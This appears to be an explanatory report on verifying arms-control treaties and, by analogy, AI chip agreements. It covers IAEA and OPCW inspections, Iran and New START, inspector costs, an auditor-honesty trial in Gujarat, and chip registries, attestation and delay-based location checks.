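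A government that demands an inspection may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused government can demand an inspection in return. Governments have had less confrontational options, such as private questions, the OPCW team that examined Syria's declaration, and investigations of alleged attacks. The longer the right to demand an inspection goes unused, the more a first request would look like a serious diplomatic attack.

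Inspections are easier to request when they do not imply an accusation. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker finds that inspectors investigate suspicious sites much more often under this protocol because doing so is politically easier.

### Iran

Outsiders, this time an exiled opposition group, also exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then went to Iran and found violations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme, and the agency gained rights well beyond ordinary safeguards. It could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore concentrate, which would have made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant.

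The IAEA began monitoring Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal in January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describe how the agency came to know less about Iran's nuclear program.

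| Date | Event | Effect on the agency's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the 2015 deal and the Additional Protocol | No access to centrifuge workshops or undeclared locations |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the cameras installed under the deal | Permanent gap in the record of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites, and inspectors leave | No continuous record of enriched uranium |
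| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | Inspections stop, then resume in June at the Bushehr power plant |

Inspectors continued routine accounting of nuclear material at Iran's declared plants until shortly before the June 2025 attacks. They were at the underground Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June, three days before the attacks began. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it.

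On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to open another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the attacks began that day.

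Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but declared it void in November, when the agency's board passed another resolution. The agency had to rely on satellite images. By February 2026, commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

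Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report, records that the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that summer, on 17 June. Under the memorandum, a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, and one possible method was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later, on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

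On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It had visited Bushehr but still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained any nuclear material. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown.

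None of this proves that Iran has moved the uranium or is making a bomb. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the widespread impression was that the stock had not moved. Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, but the agency says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. A state might withhold the location of its uranium because it fears another attack, or because it is diverting the material.

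If inspectors return, they will have to measure what they find and compare it with the old estimate. Suppose they find 395 kg of the most enriched uranium. The missing 46 kg would exceed a significant quantity, but it might be under rubble or in a secret plant, or it might have escaped as gas when a bomb hit its container. Without a continuous record, inspectors would have to search the ruins to decide among these explanations.

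### The end of New START

New START lost its verification in stages. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data that year. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of on-site inspections to 2023, but none had taken place since the 2020 pause.

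Both governments said they would keep to the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but neither could fully check the other. Governments can count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. Fox News cites expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side. These estimates do not prove a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry.

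New START expired on 5 February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia agreed to restore contacts between their militaries and to start new talks quickly. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's limits, but Washington wanted a broader agreement that included China, and China refused to join.

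When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant there was no dialogue between the two countries (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reported in October that no one had extended or replaced the treaty. Trump said that month he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese presidents. Informal restraint and talk of negotiations have not restored inspections or a shared list of weapons.

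### What exposed the violations

Inspectors' success has depended heavily on whether they could already visit the relevant site.

| What the state hid | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's additional plutonium separation | Months after the declaration | Samples from a declared site |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About ten years | Defeat in war, then inspections of any site |
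| Iraq's biological weapons | Four years of intensive inspections | Import records and a defector |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years under the treaty | A defector |
| Syria's undeclared munitions | More than 12 years | A change of government |

Baker reports that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq's 1990 plan to take inspected fuel comes close to being an exception. Otherwise, states that wanted a bomb have usually built separate, secret plants, which suggests that they expected inspectors to notice diversion from a declared one.

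Baker finds that the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and has no comparably thorough method of its own. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, and their visit can then produce evidence that other governments will accept. They can also test a doubtful tip on site, as they did in Iraq with the claim about the aluminium tubes. In North Korea, samples showed that the country's declaration was false and satellite photographs suggested where to find the rest of the evidence, but inspectors still needed permission to enter.

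Governments gave inspectors access when they wanted to prove something or had little choice. South Africa wanted to rejoin the world economy, Iraq had lost a war, and Syria's new rulers had no reason to protect Assad's secrets. Iran gave the International Atomic Energy Agency its widest access in exchange for relief from sanctions, then withdrew it after the United States reimposed them, even though the inspectors' instruments were as good as before.

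### Violations that no one has found

The historical record includes only the violations that someone eventually discovered. Suppose ten states cheat and each has a 30% chance of exposure. On average, three cases become public, and a historian who looks only at those will find that every known cheat was caught, even though the true detection rate is 30%.

This weakens Baker's most encouraging result, that the strongest verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. He counts at most a few known attempts to seriously violate these treaties. Even if a system had faced exactly three attempts and caught all three, its chance of catching each one could be as low as 37%, because a system with that chance would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Baker also describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret nuclear plants.

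Some cases are more informative because the truth came out independently of the inspections. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed a programme that the IAEA had missed, while the occupation after 2003 confirmed ElBaradei's judgement. The fall of Assad confirmed that the OPCW had been right to doubt Syria's declaration. There are too few such cases to calculate a reliable detection rate, and they come from states that were defeated in war or whose governments fell, so they exclude any stable state that has kept its secret.

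The record also leaves out successful deterrence. A government that considered cheating but decided against it because it expected inspectors to catch it would look the same as one that never considered it. Counting only exposed violations can therefore understate how useful inspections are. Inspections also look more reliable than they are when only known failures are counted, because that count misses undetected violations.

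## Who inspects, and what does it cost?

The inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate worked for the United States government, one of the two parties to the treaty. Those who went to Iraq and Syria mostly worked for international organisations. Companies often deal with a third kind of inspector, a private auditor whom the company chooses and pays.

### Inspection by the other party

A rival government has a strong motive to find violations, and it can compare what its inspectors see with its own satellite images and intelligence. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the INF Treaty. Under START, the agency trained American inspectors, organised their visits to Russian sites and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones, according to Wasil and colleagues. It became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998.

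Disputes are harder to settle, because no higher authority can overrule the two parties. START had a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts, which met in private and decided by consensus. It resolved the disputes that came before it, but only because both governments wanted to keep the treaty working. In January 2023, the US State Department complained that Russia had not met with the United States in New START's equivalent commission since October 2021.

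Mutual inspection also becomes unwieldy as more states join. If each of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to inspect all the others, there would be 37,056 pairings of inspector and inspected state (193 × 192). Many members could not afford to send a team of specialist chemists on even one visit.

### Inspection by an organisation

Members of a multilateral treaty can share the cost of one inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that its findings are also harder for an accused state to dismiss as politically motivated.

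The member states still control the organisation. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, 13 of which have reserved seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself. An organisation must also spread its effort across its members. A country with a large civil nuclear industry takes up many inspector days even if no one suspects it, whereas a rival government can concentrate on the one country that worries it.

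### Which treaties use which inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in the 33 treaties of the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University. They distinguished three arrangements: states inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation, or the treaty gives the work to an existing one. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and an organisation's inspectors in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

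These percentages would fit 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, for a total of 99. If those are the underlying numbers, the bilateral pattern is very strong, but slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an organisation's inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, lets certain member states inspect one another's research stations directly.

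The 99 mechanisms were not all chosen independently, because one treaty can contain several kinds of inspection and the same two governments negotiated many of the bilateral treaties. Washington and Moscow may have preferred their own inspectors because the objects were nuclear missiles, rather than because there were only two parties. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of the subject.

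The percentages also don't measure which arrangement works better. They cover what governments agreed to and leave out treaties that failed because governments could not agree on inspectors. The analysis was also done quickly, at a two-day research event in April 2026. It supports the modest conclusion that an organisation is a common choice when many states take part.

It also finds that organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This may be because a permanent organisation can spread the cost of cameras, seals and data links over many sites and years. But the civil nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects also suit cameras better than missile bases do, which may explain part of the difference.

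### Three budgets

The main figures come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), a budget decision by the OPCW (2025), and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Organisation | Budget for 2026 | People | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, safeguards only | €171.4 million | Over 14,000 calendar days in the field (2023) | Nearly 3,000 field verifications (2025) |
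| OPCW | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification | About 100 inspectors | 210 at industrial sites (planned for 2026) |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 325 staff, 33 of them in the on-site inspection division | None under the treaty |

The IAEA figure is 39% of the agency's operating budget and excludes capital spending. With capital spending included, the total for safeguards is €172.4 million. The number of days in the field comes from Nuclear Engineering International and is equivalent to about 38 inspectors working every day of the year. The CTBTO receives its money partly in dollars and partly in euros, and its total counts one euro as one dollar.

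No comparable budget exists for INF and START, because each government paid for its own inspectors and escorts, mostly through its defence ministry. Thirty inspectors at Votkinsk for 13 years amounts to 390 person-years of work at a single factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest that New START may have had no permanent inspectors at missile factories partly because of the expense and partly because the two countries trusted each other more.

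Governments have held the budgets of the IAEA, CTBTO and OPCW flat despite rising prices. At the IAEA, this meant cutting 3.8% a year from the original budget proposal. Members also pay late. According to the EU, members had yet to pay the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for 2025. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected 84% of the dollar part of that year's contributions, compared with 95% a year earlier. At the OPCW, 32 states were behind on their payments. The organisations inspect or monitor the same states that owe them money.

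### What one inspection costs

The IAEA's safeguards budget works out to about €57,000 for each of its 3,000 field verifications, and the OPCW's verification budget works out to about €158,000 for each of its 210 inspections. A similar average can't be calculated for the CTBTO because it has no inspections.

The IAEA's budget and its count cover different things, so they don't show that it is almost three times as efficient as the OPCW. The budget also pays for laboratories, equipment, training and analysis at headquarters, including work on more than 2,800 commercial satellite images that the IAEA bought in 2025. The agency also has to stay ready to return to North Korea, where it has had no inspectors for years.

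The IAEA bases its conclusions about a state only partly on inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare inspection findings with the state's own reports and with other information, such as news articles, scientific papers and material from other governments. Software collects public documents twice a day, and analysts check whether each one is relevant. If this work prevents a pointless visit, it saves money but raises the average cost of the remaining visits.

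The verification budget behind the OPCW's figure also covers inspections connected with chemical weapons themselves, which are not among the 210. The OPCW's work in Syria depends mainly on voluntary contributions, and the 2026 budget provides only €438,498 for a special Syria fund. The figure therefore leaves out most of the cost of the mission that found dozens of undeclared munitions.

An average is also a poor guide to the cost of one more inspection. The OPCW plans 241 industrial inspections in 2027, 31 more than in 2026, while its verification budget rises by about €963,000. If the extra inspections accounted for the whole increase, each would cost about €31,000, a fifth of the average. The OPCW already has most of the staff, laboratories and equipment it needs.

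The number of inspections is partly a political choice. The Indian delegation's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) objected to the plan for 210 inspections a year, arguing that the OPCW should return to the 241 a year it carried out before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to these inspections, so 210 visits reach about 4% of them a year, and 241 would reach about 5%.

Spending more does not help if a state refuses entry. The EU (2026) noted that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. For 75 other states, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. An inspection that settles a serious doubt may be worth more than a cheaper one that confirms what everyone already believed.

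### One visit to a chemical plant

Most of the OPCW's industrial inspections are routine and imply no suspicion. For example, some plants make ordinary organic chemicals but have equipment that their owners could adapt for making weapons. The OPCW chooses which of these plants to inspect by a random draw, weighted by their location and the information in their declarations. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of these plants and a similar category combined.

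The OPCW gives the host government at least 120 hours' notice. The government has already had a chance to object to any of the OPCW's inspectors by name, but it cannot reject one after learning of a particular visit. When the team arrives in the country, officials may check that its instruments are the approved models and keep out any that are not. Escorts then accompany the inspectors to the plant.

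Plant staff begin with a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules. The inspection itself normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration, looking in particular for signs of the most dangerous chemicals on the convention's lists. If they want a photograph, the host takes it. Plant staff usually take any samples while the inspectors watch.

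Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing. A host official signs only to confirm receipt. The inspectors complete a factual report within ten days. The report, with any comments from the host, must reach the head of the OPCW within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unclear, the head asks the government to explain, and can take the matter to the organisation's executive council if the explanation is inadequate.

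A disputed chemical finding may require another visit. In August 2025, inspectors took a sample at an undeclared site in Syria that tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. The OPCW (2026) reported that they returned in January 2026 and collected four more samples for analysis at laboratories it had approved. The convention calls for at least two such laboratories to analyse samples sent off site, so that one laboratory's mistake does not decide the result.

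Under START, inspectors arrived before the host learned which missile base they would visit, whereas a chemical company has five days to prepare. The company could remove some evidence in that time, but large equipment is hard to replace so quickly, and a routine visit mainly tests whether the declaration is plausible.

### What the host pays

The OPCW reimburses the host government for expenses such as the inspection team's accommodation and transport, but this does not cover all of the plant's costs. Managers have to collect records, brief staff and decide how to protect trade secrets, and they may have to slow production during the visit.

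An inspection can be expensive for the company inspected even if it adds little to the inspectorate's budget. In an invented example, 20 employees each spend four days on an inspection, at €500 per employee per day, and the company loses half a day's income, which is normally €150,000 a day. The visit costs the company €115,000. The cost may be much higher for a company with valuable secrets to protect than for one of the same size without any.

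A nuclear plant that handles plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid may have to stop and clean out its equipment so that staff can measure the stock. Missile treaties also created work for the hosts. The Soviet Union provided buildings for CargoScan, and American sites held practice inspections before the first Soviet teams arrived in 1988.

Permanent monitoring can reduce some of these costs. A camera does not need an escort, and an instrument that measures material as it moves may let the plant keep running. But the host must install and power the equipment, and accept being monitored all the time rather than for a few days a year.

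### Finding and keeping inspectors

An inspector needs technical knowledge, the ability to write accurate reports, and the skill to disagree with a host without ending the visit. Governments that inspect each other can choose inspectors from their armed forces, intelligence agencies and laboratories. An international organisation has to recruit from many countries, partly so that no single government dominates it.

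Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They argue that these salaries have been workable because many inspectors have few private employers to choose from, unlike senior machine learning engineers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million at leading AI companies.

The OPCW also limits its staff's service to seven years. This lets more countries place their nationals there and brings in people with recent experience in industry or the military. But in a staff of 100 inspectors who join at an even rate and all stay for seven years, about 14 leave every year, and the average inspector has been there for only three and a half years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a loss of expertise. Inspectors who must soon look for another job may also hesitate to offend a government or company that could offer one, although permanent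 inspectors could face similar pressure from their home countries.

The CTBTO trains people nominated by member states for a possible inspection rather than employing a standing force of inspectors, and its own staff prepare the equipment and procedures. These skills fade without practice, so the organisation planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported plans to send about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. An exercise can test whether a team finds what the organisers have planted, but not whether a suspected government would let the team in.

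### Auditors whom the polluter pays

A private auditor may know an industry well and can start work without a new international organisation. The usual weakness is that the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the customer.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the existing system.

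For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Auditors under the existing system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeated measurements at the same plants showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, apparently because they had learned that such readings would satisfy both the customer and the regulator.

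Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than a few unusually honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

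Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The changes probably support each other. Random assignment would do little if a plant could still withhold the fee, and if nobody checked the results, a guaranteed fee might encourage an auditor to do no work. If someone re-measures one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

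More inspections alone achieved less. Around the same time as the audit trial, the same four economists arranged for the regulator to visit some plants in Gujarat more often, with the extra visits chosen at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they found that these plants improved their compliance only slightly. The random visits uncovered fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices did, probably because its officials already had some idea where to look. An inspectorate may therefore need random visits to keep everyone alert and targeted visits to find the worst offenders.

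### From factories to states

Treaty organisations already have some of the features that worked in Gujarat. Members pay into a common budget instead of hiring their own inspectors, and the organisation decides whom to send. Sending samples to more than one laboratory serves a similar purpose to re-measuring smoke. But a state can object to individual inspectors or delay its contribution, and the other members may tolerate this to keep it in the treaty.

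Gujarat also had a regulator with the legal authority to close any plant, so a truthful report could lead to a penalty. No body has comparable authority over states. North Korea refused a special inspection after samples had shown that its declaration was false, and a more honest auditor would not have changed that outcome.

The trial is more directly relevant to companies inside a state, including any AI developer that must hire an outside auditor. A government could assign the auditors and hold the money used to pay them, and international inspectors could repeat a random sample of the audits. Other states would still have to consider whether the government and its auditors were colluding. The inspectors would need to choose the sample themselves and take their own measurements, because rereading the auditors' paperwork would only confirm that it was consistent.

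Even this arrangement would cover only declared sites, since no auditor would be assigned to a factory the government left off its list.

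## Can AI chips be counted and located?

A handful of factories make nearly all the world's advanced chips, much as a small number of plants enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If inspectors recorded every chip as it left the factory, their list would not depend on the owners' honesty.

### Chips and plutonium

Chips are easier to account for in some ways. Like missiles, they are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, and nobody can take a little from each of many chips. The manufacturer can also build a secret key into each chip, which lets inspectors verify its identity electronically.

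But companies buy, resell and rent chips as ordinary goods, and replace them quickly. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Plutonium-239, by contrast, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so old stocks matter indefinitely.

Rapid replacement gives owners many opportunities to report a working chip as scrap. It also makes older, unregistered chips less important. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. If that continued, then two years after a registry began, chips sold before it would make up about 16% of all the capacity ever sold, and after three years about 6%. Owners could still use those older chips until they wore out.

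### Where a count could start

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost all advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten find no other packager with comparable scale and yield.

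Packaging is a natural place to start a count because it turns separate parts into a working AI chip. Inspectors could compare the parts that enter with the chips that leave. Suppose each chip needs one processor and six stacks of memory, and a plant takes in a million processors and six million stacks. If it reports 950,000 good chips and 50,000 rejects, inspectors have to examine the rejects, because a working chip recorded as scrap could leave without a serial number. Memory provides a second check, since a secret packaging plant would need to get it from one of very few companies.

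The count would also have to cover Chinese factories, which produce chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can currently build a covert factory for the most advanced chips, because such a factory is too large and complex. They expect this to change only if much simpler chips become sufficient for dangerous AI. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the parties could halt production there.

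After packaging, the chips reach buyers through many channels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, while others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They are not allowed to avoid finding this out, but they have little reason to follow each chip to its final owner.

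### Following a chip through its life

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these controls, knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer but usually not how many the customer still has. Only data centres with a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. A registry for an international agreement could work as follows.

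| Stage | What goes in the registry | How someone could cheat | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and the public half of the chip's key | Record a good chip as scrap | Compare parts with output |
| Transfer | Separate notices from seller and buyer | Sell to a front company | Match the notices and investigate the buyer |
| Installation | Building and rack | Declare chips that never arrived | Count chips on site |
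| Operation | Repairs and moves | Remove chips between visits | Seals, cameras and surprise visits |
| Disposal | Date and method of destruction | Report a working chip as broken | Watch the destruction |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend locating chips once and then keeping them under observation. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also seal the racks, although staff would have to break the seals to make repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, staff at a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace roughly nine a week, few enough for inspectors to log each one.

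Inspectors could also ask the owner to send in a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had smuggled a chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica. A rival state would probably insist on a neutral office instead.

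### How many chips to check

The sampling method for cans of plutonium also works for chips. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips, and some are missing or are not what the registry lists.

| False entries among 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |

Two inspectors could make 29 checks in a morning, but 2,950 checks would take a large team or many days. A hundred chips matter little on their own, because a hundred H100s would need more than eight years to perform the 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP that 10,000 could perform in a month.

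A state could divert a large number of chips by removing a few from each of many sites. If it has 100 data centres with 100,000 chips each, taking 100 from every site yields 10,000. Thirty random checks at one site have only a 3% chance of finding a missing chip, but thirty at every site have a 95% chance of finding at least one across the country. Inspectors should therefore plan the sample for the whole country rather than for each building.

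Honest mistakes would complicate this. If owners had reported no repairs for a year, a replacement rate of 0.45% would leave about 13 wrong entries in a sample of 3,000. Inspectors would have to trace each one before accusing anyone.

### More than a label

All these calculations assume that inspectors recognise a false entry when they select it. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. An inspector who read every sticker would have found nothing wrong. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

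A stronger check is attestation, in which a chip uses its secret key to prove its identity. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector tests the signature against the public key in the registry. A replica cannot produce a valid signature, and a recording of an old reply will not match the new number.

Even so, the signature proves only that the genuine chip is switched on somewhere. Staff could forward the inspector's request to the real chip in another country and pass back its response. To prevent this, inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks and run the test with their own equipment. They would also have to trust that nobody had extracted the key and copied it into another device, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes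 adding a fingerprint of the individual chip, so that a check would not depend on a key alone.

A simple count can still reveal a large discrepancy. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Measurement error might explain part of such a gap at a plutonium plant, but here about 50,000 chips were missing from the count.

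MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that American agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government described a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges. The gap needs explaining, but it does not show that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

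### Measuring distance by delay

On-site counts are expensive, and the chips may be moved the next day. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that after a chip was exported, nobody could know where it was or who owned it. Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate chips because the signals often do not reach inside a data centre and an owner can fake them.

Researchers instead propose timing a chip's replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. Because the message has to go there and back, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay:

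maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the landmark. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds.

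Real networks are slower because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables take indirect routes, and every device along the way adds delay. If the same chip in Singapore took 20 milliseconds to reply, the limit would rise to 3,000 kilometres, and inspectors could no longer exclude Hong Kong. They could repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion varies, or use landmarks in several places and see where the circles overlap.

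Owners can always delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. They can't make the reply travel faster than light, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could shorten the reply time by using a dedicated fibre link. This would fool a system calibrated to ordinary internet speeds. Suppose replies from Hong Kong normally take 40 milliseconds, so the system accepts anything under 30 as coming from Singapore. A chip in Hong Kong with a direct fibre link could reply in 26 milliseconds and pass. Setting the limit at 17 milliseconds would prevent this, but it would also reject more chips that are in Singapore but on slow networks.

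Tests so far are encouraging but small. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype that worked on Nvidia's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used reply times to check a cloud machine's true location against 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. One of the 169 measurement points that responded had the wrong location on file, and the method discarded the physically impossible result it produced. The two false locations that remained show that the test can exclude places more easily than it can identify one.

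Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as putting the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds. Even at that accuracy, inspectors could not reliably tell a chip in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

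That imprecision can make the method more acceptable to an owner with a sensitive site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure device could itself contact the landmarks anonymously, then prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software built into the chips would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply. Inspectors would need a deadline for installation, because a chip that does not reply might be in storage, broken or being smuggled.

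### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program that runs on the owner's servers and sends operating data to Nvidia. It can also use attestation on Nvidia's two newest chip generations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location partly from communication delays.

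The tool was optional at first, which limited its use against smugglers, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not announced a start date or penalties for refusal.

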